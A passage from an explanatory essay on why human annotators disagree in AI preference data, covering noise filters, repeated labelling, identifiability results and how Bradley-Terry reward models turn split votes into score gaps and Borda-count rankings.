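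The new annotators matched the original labels 59 percent of the time. If every pair had one right answer, and both sets of annotators made errors independently and at the same rate, each set would have been wrong about 29 percent of the time.

Yet the people who disagreed didn't rush. They spent slightly longer on each word (338 milliseconds, compared with 315 for those who agreed) and covered about the same share of the text. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, though less likely to re-read any of the text.

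Going back and forth suggests hesitation, which fits a constructed preference better than a misclick. But annotators who have criteria also hesitate when those criteria conflict, as when someone who values both brevity and completeness must choose between a brief answer and a complete one. The differences are also small, and uncovering words with a mouse isn't ordinary reading.

The traces do show one kind of error that can't be seen in the votes. Annotators tended to skip the ends of responses, and they skipped more words in the response they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). An annotator who stopped reading halfway through the long answer about the wine stain might have missed the advice on silk. Her vote would look like a preference for brevity, but she might choose the long answer in the next pair if its best advice came first.

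### One word, several questions

Annotators who interpret "helpful" differently can disagree even if each one judges consistently. Suppose a user says that she has failed her driving test for the third time and asks what to do. One response explains how examiners mark the test, another reassures her that many good drivers needed several attempts, and a third tells her to book two lessons on roundabouts. An annotator could choose any of the three as "most helpful", depending on whether they take the word to mean informative, supportive or actionable.

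Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such splits to the measuring instrument and call this measurement non-invariance, a term from psychological testing. Averaging the votes would be like averaging the answers to three different surveys. They recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, and replacing broad words such as "helpful" with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete".

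Disagreement over a broad word such as "helpful" reflects a drafting mistake when the developer had one meaning in mind. If a team wrote "helpful" but wanted the most informative answer, most annotators would presumably change their votes once told what the team meant. But a developer may use a broad word because nobody has decided what it should cover. OpenAI told its annotators to use their best judgement in borderline cases. An annotator who then rewards reassurance is applying an unstated criterion, not misreading the instructions.

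Either way, the developer should find out what annotators took the word to mean and write it down. The disagreement between the two readings is about what to do next. A better instrument settles on one meaning, and the split disappears from the data. The annotator who valued reassurance may still think that the informative answer lacks something, but she no longer has a way to record it. (Aroyo and Welty's Lewinsky example shows how a strict rule can produce agreement on a bad label.)

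A developer could check which description fits by asking annotators narrower questions, such as which response is more informative and which is more supportive. If annotators agree on the answers, they see the same qualities in the text. The developer can then ask which response this user ought to receive. If annotators still disagree, they disagree about what matters, and a clearer definition of "helpful" won't change their minds.

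### Physicians with a written criterion

Specific questions don't guarantee agreement either. In HealthBench, OpenAI's dataset for evaluating medical answers, physicians judged whether a response met one written criterion at a time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians graded each combination of response and criterion, and the graders disagreed on 22.5 percent of the combinations.

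The researchers attribute 2.4 percent of the variance in the judgements to how strict each physician was overall, 15.8 percent to which criterion the physician was applying, and the remaining 81.8 percent to judgements that vary with the case or the occasion. This overstates the noise, because the remainder also includes ordinary differences between responses, some of which meet a criterion while others plainly don't. Two physicians disagree about the same case about 22 percent of the time, which gives a better estimate. Half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance within cases, and it makes up roughly 61 percent of the total variance of 0.18.

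Physicians may read the criteria differently even though the figure for physicians is low, because someone who is strict about one criterion and lenient about another will look average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for such combinations of physician and criterion, the share of variance attributed to the criteria fell by half. This suggests that around 8 percent of the variance comes from how particular physicians apply particular criteria, which is where one would look for an unstated standard.

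Graders also disagreed more when the prompt was unclear or incomplete. Other physicians had tagged some of the prompts according to whether the user had left out relevant context or the medicine itself was uncertain. Graders disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4 percent where only the medicine was uncertain, so medical uncertainty alone barely affected disagreement. As with the underspecified prompts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, some of the disagreement seems to be about facts that the user could have supplied. But the tags explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

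No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't separate consistent differences between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's own grading. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 53 percent of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency might account for 20 to 40 percent of the unexplained variance in HealthBench, but this is a guess based on a very different task.

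### What noise filters do to a consistent minority

Many methods for training on preference data assume that unusual labels are noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 38.97 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. The figure comes from Cleanlab, a program that typically flags a label when a model trained on other examples confidently predicts a different one. Flagged labels may be errors, but an annotator with uncommon, settled tastes would produce them too. The figure also can't measure disagreement between annotators, because HH-RLHF has only one annotator per pair.

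The estimate may also reflect the format of the data. Pan and colleagues train reward models to score one response at a time, whereas HH-RLHF records only which of two responses won. If they also ran Cleanlab on single responses, a good answer that lost to a better one would have been labelled bad, and that label would look wrong. This could help explain why their estimate is so much lower, at 3.58 percent, for HelpSteer, where annotators rated each response.

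Their own method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest match between two collections. It matches labelled examples to the reward model's predictions at a cost of

cost(i, j) = squared distance between texts i and j + mismatch between label i and predicted score j

The method then leaves out the hardest-to-match share of the examples, so the reward model doesn't learn from them. The developer sets the size of that share, ideally to the proportion of noisy labels. The developer has to assume that proportion because the method doesn't estimate it.

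SelectiveRM tends to drop labels that contradict the labels on similar texts. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like the one about the wine stain, and most annotators prefer the short answer. SelectiveRM will tend to drop the labels from people who prefer the long one. It doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can't detect that the same people made the same choice every time. A minority view's labels would be more likely to survive if the view dominated some topic, because they would then agree with the labels on similar texts.

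Pan and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels in datasets with few flagged examples and checking how well the reward model predicted the untouched ones. On HelpSteer, its mean squared error was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training. The method works well on deliberately flipped labels, but applying this result to real disagreement assumes that a minority's labels resemble flipped ones, which is the question at issue.

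Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do use annotators' identities. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference t, which may be A, B or a tie, and estimates it from the votes:

P(t | votes) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, v₁) × C₂(t, v₂) × …

Here π(t) is how common true preference t is, vⱼ is annotator j's vote, and Cⱼ(t, v) is the probability that annotator j votes v when the true preference is t. The method alternates between inferring the true preferences from the annotators' records and updating those records from the inferred preferences. An annotator's reliability is their average probability of voting for the true preference.

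Suppose ten annotators judge many pairs of short and long answers, and six always choose the short one while four always choose the long one. If the procedure starts from the majority vote, it concludes that the short answer is better every time. Leaving ties aside, it gives the six a reliability of 1 and the four a reliability of 0, although all ten are perfectly consistent. Because the four always vote against the inferred truth, the procedure then treats their votes for the long answer as evidence that the short one is better. The votes would fit the formula equally well if the four were right and the six were wrong, so the procedure favours the majority only because of its starting point.

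Huang and colleagues next weight each pair by how much its annotators agree, counting reliable annotators more heavily. In this example, the four annotators in the minority get no weight, so a six-to-four split is treated as unanimous. Real minorities disagree with the majority on only some pairs, so the effect is milder. But the method cannot distinguish a reliable annotator with different criteria from an unreliable one.

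The method improves scores on automatic benchmarks. With MultiPref data, one model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6 to 38.3 percent, and most of the gain came from re-estimating the labels. The share of pairs that the method labelled as ties, and therefore discarded, rose from 12 to 29 percent. Some of these may be pairs where nobody had a strong preference, but others may be pairs where people had strong and opposite preferences.

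The results on HelpSteer2 suggest that the method can improve scores without identifying unreliable annotators. The dataset doesn't show who gave which rating, so Huang and colleagues treated each rating's position in the list as if it were a person. This produced six "annotators", though about 1,000 people had labelled the data. Scores still mostly improved, perhaps because the method discarded so many contested pairs.

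### The designer who disagreed

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of preferences about graphic design, may contain a real case of the consistent dissenter. Two groups of five professional designers ranked images from four image generators. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, ranged from 0.10 on colour harmony to 0.22 on whether the text in the image matched the prompt. In the group that judged aesthetics, the designers agreed slightly more about which image they preferred overall than about any of the four specific qualities, though each question used different prompts.

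On each of the five questions, the pair that disagreed most in this group included the same designer. If all five designers were equally prone to disagree, this would happen to at least one of them about 5 percent of the time. In the other group, one designer was in the most divided pair on three of four questions, which would happen by chance about 75 percent of the time. The evidence for an outlier is therefore stronger in the first group, although both designers also had the lowest average agreement in their groups. Each designer is in four of a group's ten pairs, so one person who disagrees with everyone can noticeably lower the group's average.

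The designers who agreed least with their colleagues probably weren't choosing at random. Each designer compared a prompt's four images two at a time, and Zhu and colleagues found no loops, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a loop on about 62 percent of prompts. Unless the collection process prevented loops, even these designers followed an order of their own on each prompt.

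Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their data contain no factions, because loops in the majority's preferences were rarer than random voting would produce. The rarity of loops is evidence against a group with many conflicting orders, but not against a group with two. If three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them in reverse, the majority always follows the first order and no loop appears, so the test would miss a consistent minority of one or two.

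They suggest giving the outliers' votes less weight or collecting a second round of annotations, rather than excluding the outliers. A second round is more informative, provided the designers rank some of the same images again.

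## Can the labels alone show which kind of disagreement it is?

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices show only how far annotators favour one response on balance. A pair on which two groups hold firm and opposite views can produce the same votes as a pair on which everybody is guessing. Repeating some of the same pairs can provide information that new votes can't, however many are collected.

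### Three quantities behind a split vote

Saravanan and colleagues assume that each annotator has a stable "type", which covers anything lasting about her that affects her choices, such as her tastes or the way she reads the instructions. If she could answer a given pair as she liked, she would choose A, choose B or decline to choose. Declining includes calling a tie, being undecided and thinking that the responses can't be compared. Two numbers describe an annotator of type z:

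a(z) = probability that she declines

m(z) = probability that she chooses A − probability that she chooses B

So m is 1 for someone who always picks A, −1 for someone who always picks B, and 0 for someone who is equally likely to pick either. Three quantities then describe the whole population:

μ (mu, aggregate preference) = average of m(z)

τ (tau, persistent disagreement) = variance of m(z)

α (alpha, non-binary mass) = average of a(z)

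τ is high when people lean in opposite directions and keep to their answers. It is 0 when everyone has the same leaning, even if each person's answer changes from day to day.

A forced choice removes the option to decline. Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator who would have declined tosses a fair coin instead, so the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. Their theorem gives the exact range of values that remain possible for a given μ:

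α ≤ 1 − |μ|  and  τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 60 percent of annotators choose the short answer about the wine stain, μ is 0.2, but α could be as high as 0.8 and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. Suppose eight of ten annotators have no preference and the other two prefer the short answer. If the eight split evenly, the short answer wins by six votes to four, although nobody prefers the long one.

The limits exist because an annotator who often declines can't also lean strongly towards A or B. To show that every combination within the limits is possible, Saravanan and colleagues start with two populations that have the same μ and α. In one, all annotators are identical and τ is 0. In the other, each annotator always gives the same answer, and τ is as high as the limits allow. Mixing the two populations in different proportions produces every value of τ in between.

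An even split could come from any of these populations:

| Population | μ | τ | α | Forced choices | Repeated choices that differ | "Neither" answers, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two stable camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50–50 | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone would decline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Collecting more forced choices doesn't help tell the three populations apart, because all three produce the same ones. Any test that uses only these labels to distinguish two of the populations will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two.

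Undecided annotators may not choose as if flipping a fair coin. They might tend to pick the shorter answer so that they can move on. If nobody has a preference but 60 percent pick the shorter answer for this reason, the labels again split 60–40, even though the true μ is 0. Without knowing how undecided people choose, a developer can't recover even μ.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a compatible conclusion without assuming anything about annotators. They show that preference data encode the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt, which is the same information as μ. They also work out when the Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities exactly. The odds must multiply, so if A beats B by 3 to 2 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 3 to 1. Data can meet this condition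 even when annotators disagree deeply. For example, if every pair splits 50–50, all the odds are 1 to 1 and the model fits exactly, whichever of the three populations voted.

It is just as hard to tell the size of a quality difference from the votes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that, in a model where some prompts are noisier to judge than others, binary choices determine only the gap between two rewards divided by the noise. A gap of 0.41 with a noise level of 1 and a gap of 4.1 with a noise level of 10 both produce a 60–40 split.

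### Asking the same annotator twice

Developers can measure τ by showing some annotators the same pair again. To see how, count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The product of two labels is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so

P(labels differ) = (1 − average product) / 2

The labels of two randomly chosen annotators are independent, so their average product is μ². When one annotator of type z answers twice, the average product is m(z)². Averaged over all annotators, this is μ² + τ, because a variance equals the average square minus the square of the average. Therefore

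disagreement between annotators = (1 − μ²) / 2

disagreement within annotators = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

and subtracting one from the other gives

between − within = τ / 2

If annotators contradict each other no more often than they contradict themselves, there is no persistent disagreement.

With a 60–40 split, the rate of disagreement between annotators is (1 − 0.04)/2 = 0.48. If annotators see the two answers about the wine stain again and 10 percent change their choice, τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.10) = 0.76. This is close to its maximum of 0.96, so most people have a settled answer. If 48 percent change their choice, τ is 0 and there are no stable camps.

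These figures describe a large population. Among the ten annotators themselves, disagreement is 53 percent, because nobody is paired with herself. Calculating 0.48 from only ten votes would underestimate τ by about 0.1 on average, and Saravanan and colleagues provide a correction. Chance is a bigger problem, because if one annotator in ten changes her choice, the standard error of τ from the repeats alone is about 0.19, so the true value could easily be as low as 0.4.

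The average τ over many pairs is much easier to estimate. Suppose two annotators judge each of 500 pairs and one of them judges it again. If judgements on different pairs are independent, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.1 at the rates in the example. A developer could learn from this how much of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent, but not which pairs it comes from.

Existing data seldom allow even this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

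### When the second answer depends on the first

The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent once her type is fixed. Memory breaks this assumption. If a fraction r of annotators remember their first answer and simply give it again, the estimate becomes

estimated τ = τ + r × (1 − μ² − τ)

If annotators split 60–40 and all of them are wavering, the true τ is 0. If half of them repeat their earlier answer from memory, the share who change their answer falls from 48 to 24 percent, and the estimated τ rises to 0.48. A developer would wrongly conclude that there is substantial persistent disagreement. If the true τ is 0.76, the same share answering from memory raises the estimate only to 0.86. The error is therefore largest when annotators have no settled views.

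Habits can have a similar effect. An annotator who has no preference but always picks the left-hand response will look decisive if both sessions show the responses in the same order. Swapping the order in the second session reveals the habit, because she will then pick the other response.

The gap between sessions matters too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that labels shift with the annotator's state at the time. If she judges a pair twice in one evening while tired, her tiredness affects both answers and looks like part of her type. A longer gap reduces this problem and gives her time to forget her first answer, but she may also change her mind for good reasons, which lowers τ.

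For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing their models. These rates aren't enough to calculate τ, because the formula also needs the rate at which different people disagree about the same pairs. The study also counted a move to "about the same" as a change, although the participant hadn't switched to the other response. Still, asking people how strongly they prefer a response looks like an easy way to find labels they are more likely to repeat.

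### Letting annotators decline to choose

If annotators can answer "neither", α is the share who do, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. The extra option separates people who waver from people who have no preference, which repeated forced choices can't do. But it doesn't reveal τ, because two stable camps and a population of waverers can give the same answers when asked once. A developer therefore needs both these answers and repeated forced choices to determine α, μ and τ.

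Repeats narrow the range of α. If μ is 0.2 and τ is 0.76, at most 20 percent of answers could have been "neither". If τ is 0, the limit is 80 percent.

A single "neither" button also combines different answers. One annotator may find the two wine-stain answers equally good. Another may think the short one is better for cotton and the long one for silk, so neither is better overall. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would distinguish them. If annotators also judged some pairs more than once, a developer could check whether the same people decline each time, and whether those who often decline tend to favour one response when they do choose.

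*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes another format, in which people rating a single output mark every rating they consider reasonable. If this format were adapted to preference pairs, the annotator thinking about cotton and silk could mark both "short is better" and "long is better". The paper finds that a forced choice captures less information than this format when the task is underspecified.

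However, people differ widely in how often they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator never called a tie while another did so in 25.7 percent of comparisons. Annotators who called more ties tended to agree less with the group's consensus, and the researchers suspect that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. So α partly measures how willing people are to choose, and a developer shouldn't read it as the exact share of people without a preference.

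### Average, personalise or ask?

Saravanan and colleagues turn these quantities into a rule, with a threshold for each:

- If α is above its threshold, collect more information or abstain.
- If α is at or below its threshold but τ is above its own, personalise, meaning that the system should preserve the different preferences.
- If neither is above its threshold, "denoise", meaning that the developer can treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

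The rule checks α first because the researchers consider it safer to ask for more information before acting on answers that people may not have wanted to give. However, this can lead the developer to ask again when most people have already given a clear answer. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, this happens if 20 percent of annotators decline and the other 80 percent split evenly into two settled camps.

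They tested the rule on simulated annotators, using 360 pairs divided equally among cases where the right action was to denoise, personalise or ask. All three groups had the same set of values for μ, so forced choices could not separate them. Each pair received 512 ordinary labels, plus 2 to 64 repeats and the same number of answers from a form that allowed "neither".

With ordinary labels alone, the researchers could only choose one action for every pair, which was right a third of the time. Adding repeats identified the pairs that called for personalising but didn't separate those that called for asking from those that called for denoising. Adding a "neither" option instead identified the pairs that called for asking but left the other two groups mixed together. The researchers could identify all three groups only by using both repeats and the "neither" option.

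The simulated annotators obeyed the theorem's assumptions, so the test confirms the mathematics but can't show whether the rule would work with real people. The test also used far more labels per pair than developers usually have. MultiPref, for example, has four. Even with 16 repeats, the estimated τ of an evenly split "denoise" pair would exceed the threshold by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers' formal guarantee of choosing the right action for one such pair with 95 percent confidence would require roughly 9,000 repeats and 36,000 ordinary labels. This is a worst-case bound, and a developer would need far fewer in practice, but it is a good reason to apply the rule to groups of similar pairs rather than to single pairs.

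### Can a third response replace a second label?

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis offer a way to learn about stable differences between annotators without asking anyone twice. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between annotators. If half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite, they split 50–50 on every pair, whether the weights are large or small. Anonymous pairwise choices therefore can't reveal the weights, even with one choice from each of infinitely many people.

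Their solution is to ask each person to choose the best of three responses. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer differ only in length. Each step up in length lowers the score by two points for one group of people and raises it by two for another. If the groups are equally large, about 44 percent of people will choose the short answer, 12 percent the medium one and 44 percent the long one. If nobody cares about length, each answer will get a third of the votes. With enough variety in the responses and some further conditions, one such choice per person determines the whole distribution of weights.

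This doesn't contradict Saravanan and colleagues, because it assumes a formula for how people choose. A single group of annotators who wavered between the short and long answers, and rarely wanted the medium one, would produce the same 44, 12 and 44 percent. The formula rules out such annotators when length is the only feature, but a developer would have to ask some annotators again to confirm that there are none.

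In a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, training models on choices among three responses instead of pairs brought modest practical gains. For the opposite types, these models predicted preferences with 58.4 percent accuracy, compared with 51.5 and 55.0 percent for models trained on pairs. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 percent. Models given the true types during training reached 71 to 77 percent.

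Knowing which labels came from the same person helps more reliably than trying to infer this from the labels. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes an attempt to separate two simulated annotators with opposite tastes in coffee temperature without using their identities. The method worked in a small example but failed in a larger one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even minimal information about annotators can substantially improve training.

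### What a high τ leaves open

Suppose a careful study finds that τ is 0.76 for the wine-stain pair, with almost no "neither" answers. The people who chose the long answer would mostly choose it again. But τ would be the same whether they were applying an unstated criterion, giving completeness more weight, taking "helpful" to mean "informative" or picturing an old stain on silk.

Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator's type can include lasting values or a different understanding of the task, and their mathematics doesn't distinguish the two. A persistent mistake also counts as part of a type. Someone who habitually stops reading long answers halfway through will keep choosing the short one, so repeated labels can reveal an occasional slip but can't show that this habit is a mistake.

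To narrow the causes, developers can change one thing at a time and see whether the split changes:

| What the developer changes | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the fabric and the age of the stain to the prompt | The split shrinks | Missing facts |
| Replaces "more helpful" with "more informative" | The split shrinks | Different readings of the instructions |
| Shows the long answer one paragraph at a time | More people choose it | Incomplete reading |
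| Adds or removes one property of a response | Some people's choices change and others' don't | A criterion that only some people apply |

These results still need interpretation because a narrower question can hide a disagreement without resolving it. For example, annotators who know the shirt's fabric may still disagree about how much detail its owner needs.

Explanations can help with persistent mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (2024) asked annotators to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to explain their labels. The annotators later judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators checked their own work, and to 0.69 after they checked each other's. For preference pairs, the reviewers would have to judge whether a reason makes sense, not whether they share it, or the check would remove minority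 tastes along with mistakes. A fixed menu of reasons may not be enough. De Langis and colleagues offered annotators options such as "more accurate" and "more concise", and found only a borderline link between the reason chosen and agreement (p = 0.055).

Pairs that differ in one property give the most direct evidence about criteria and weights. A developer could write four versions of the wine-stain answer, short and long, each with and without the explanation about hot water. Suppose one annotator, over many similar sets, chooses the longer answer only 30 percent of the time when the explanation is the same in both. When length is the same, she chooses the answer with the explanation 80 percent of the time. Converting these rates to log-odds gives her weights:

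length: log(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85

explanation: log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

Their sum is 0.54, which corresponds to a 63 percent chance that she picks a long answer with the explanation over a short one without it. Her vote in the original pair would look like a preference for long answers, even though she counts length against a response. The developer can also check the 63 percent prediction. If she chooses the long answer 90 percent of the time, the effects of the two properties don't simply add together, and perhaps she dislikes length only when the extra text contains nothing new.

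Chidambaram and colleagues give the general result behind this example. If scores are weighted sums of known features, and an annotator judges enough pairs that vary those features independently, her choice probabilities determine her weights exactly. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, so this quickly becomes impractical for a long list. It is also hard to change only one property of a real answer. Adding an explanation normally makes the answer longer, so the developer has to cut something else or compare the explanation with a passage of equal length that adds little. Someone must also already suspect that the explanation matters before writing a version without it.

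## What do reward models do with disagreement?

Developers seldom ask annotators to judge a pair twice or let them decline to choose, so reward models usually learn from one forced choice per annotator, often with just one annotator per pair. When a pair does have several votes, most datasets reduce them to a single majority label. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, say that several prominent projects train only on majority labels and discard the vote shares as noise.

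### Majority votes and missing pairs

The first release of HelpSteer2 shows how much disagreement can be removed before training starts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*HelpSteer2*, 2024) had at least three annotators rate each response, and recruited two more when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. They kept only the three annotations that agreed most. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, also removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped the pairs on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than 2 points, about 10 percent of the samples. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

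Cohen's kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 over this process. Part of the rise probably came from the researchers clarifying how to handle difficult cases such as unclear prompts. But selecting the annotations that agree raises kappa even if nobody's judgement improves. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the three that agree most makes random choices look unanimous.

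Wang and colleagues knew that some differences reflect personal preference, and chose the 2-point threshold as a compromise between losing data and keeping noise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset, also drops pairs with large disagreements, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something. The filter removes pairs with either problem, though the two are very different. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of people's preferences between images, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair. *HPSv3* set them no fixed standard, on the grounds that preferences are subjective, but it was trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 percent.

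After a contested pair is removed, the reward model still has to score similar responses. Suppose a developer drops the wine-stain pair and every pair like it. The assistant will still produce short and long answers during training, and the reward model will score them by extrapolating from pairs on which annotators agreed. If a concise answer beat a rambling one in most of those pairs, the short answer about the stain could score much higher than the long one.

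Another option is to keep the vote shares. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on voting theory and AI, distinguishes "hard" labels, which record only the winner, from "soft" labels, which record a distribution such as 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B. Soft labels can preserve legitimate disagreement. Training on every vote separately has the same effect, provided each pair counts equally.

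### Why a 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.41

Let d be the short answer's score minus the long answer's. For a soft label of 60–40, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability σ(d) equals the short answer's 0.6 share of the vote, so d is again ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

This calculation uses only the vote share. The gap is 0.41 whether six annotators in ten always choose the short answer and the other four always choose the long one, or each of the ten picks the short answer 60 percent of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two scores.

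A smaller margin doesn't necessarily change which response wins. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that detect hate speech. Replacing majority labels with soft labels lowered the program's confidence from 0.71 to 0.65 when it made mistakes about whether posts were hateful or merely offensive, but didn't significantly improve its accuracy on any group of contested posts.

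With a majority label, the loss is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, even past 0.41. In practice, limited training and conflicting labels on similar pairs keep d finite, but if it reached 3, the reward model would predict that 95 percent of annotators prefer the short answer.

Even a gap of 0.41 can have a large effect on the assistant. Developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting from its starting point. If d is the gap and β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the short answer over the long one by exp(d/β). If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the final odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as the votes. When β is 0.1, they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant almost always gives the short answer. Halpern and colleagues call this amplification of majority views preference collapse.

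### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, developed a general account of what happens when a reward model lacks information that affected annotators' choices. They call this information hidden context. In their model, u(a, z) is the utility of response a in hidden context z, and

P(a beats b) = share of contexts z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z)

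with ties counting as half. The reward model sees the responses but not z, so it has to give each response one score that somehow combines all the contexts.

The hidden context can be an annotator's identity, if people have different tastes, or the instructions, if a developer merges helpfulness judgements from some people with harmlessness judgements from others. It can also be random noise in a person's judgement. Hidden context is therefore a much broader idea than an unstated criterion, and a developer who detects it may have found only inconsistent annotators.

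### Training as a Borda count

The central theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues is that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that rewards a candidate for every rival it beats on a voter's list. For a set of n responses, the Borda count of a is its average probability of winning:

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a beats b), summed over all b

The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. When the loss is at its minimum, a small change to one response's score can't reduce it. Setting the slope to zero for response a gives

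Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b)

where both sums run over all b and a comparison of a with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets.

Let G(x) = Σ σ(x − r(b)), so that the left side is G(r(a)). G is the same function for every response and increases with x, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite even if one response wins every comparison, but G still increases with x and the ranking is the same.

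With two responses, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With three, it can overturn one, as an example from the paper shows:

| Response | Value to annotators | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Response a beats each of the others by 60 percent to 40 percent and has the highest average value. But b beats c by 90 to 10, and these extra wins put b first in the reward model's ranking. Its score is about 0.15 above a's, so the model predicts that 54 percent of annotators prefer b to a, when only 40 percent do. If c weren't in the set, a would come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

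Real preference data only roughly fit these assumptions. Most responses appear in one or a few comparisons, and the reward model has to infer from similar responses how they would fare against others. The theorem describes a tendency of the method, not the exact ranking that a particular reward model will produce. (Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, which matters when developers let votes decide which criteria to adopt.)

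### When a minority cares more

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the practical danger with an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for low-income students. For the minority who qualify, the information could determine whether they can afford college.

Let response A leave the grant out and response B explain it. Suppose 60 percent of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 10:

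average utility of A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

average utility of B = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

A wins the vote by 60 to 40, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. By average utility, B is far better.

This verdict assumes that utilities can be compared between people, so that one point for a richer student is worth as much as one point for a poorer student. We can't infer this from the votes, because multiplying the majority's utilities by 20 would raise A's average to 12 without changing any user's vote. Asking how strongly people prefer a response would help only if they all meant the same thing by "much better".

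Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with a simple example that no algorithm can always identify the option with the higher average value from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so even unlimited votes can't distinguish them.

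Ordinary inconsistency is less of a problem. Under mild conditions, if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, the reward model still ranks responses by average utility. The ranking can go wrong when hidden context affects some responses far more than others, as a student's income does here. But giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always an improvement, since it could let the people with the most extreme views decide the ranking.

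### Score gaps on diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models behave on real disagreements. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, holding out 500 pairs from each dataset for testing. Some models learned from majority or other combined labels, and others learned from every annotator's label. Most used the Bradley–Terry formula, but some of the HelpSteer2 models used regression to predict the helpfulness ratings directly.

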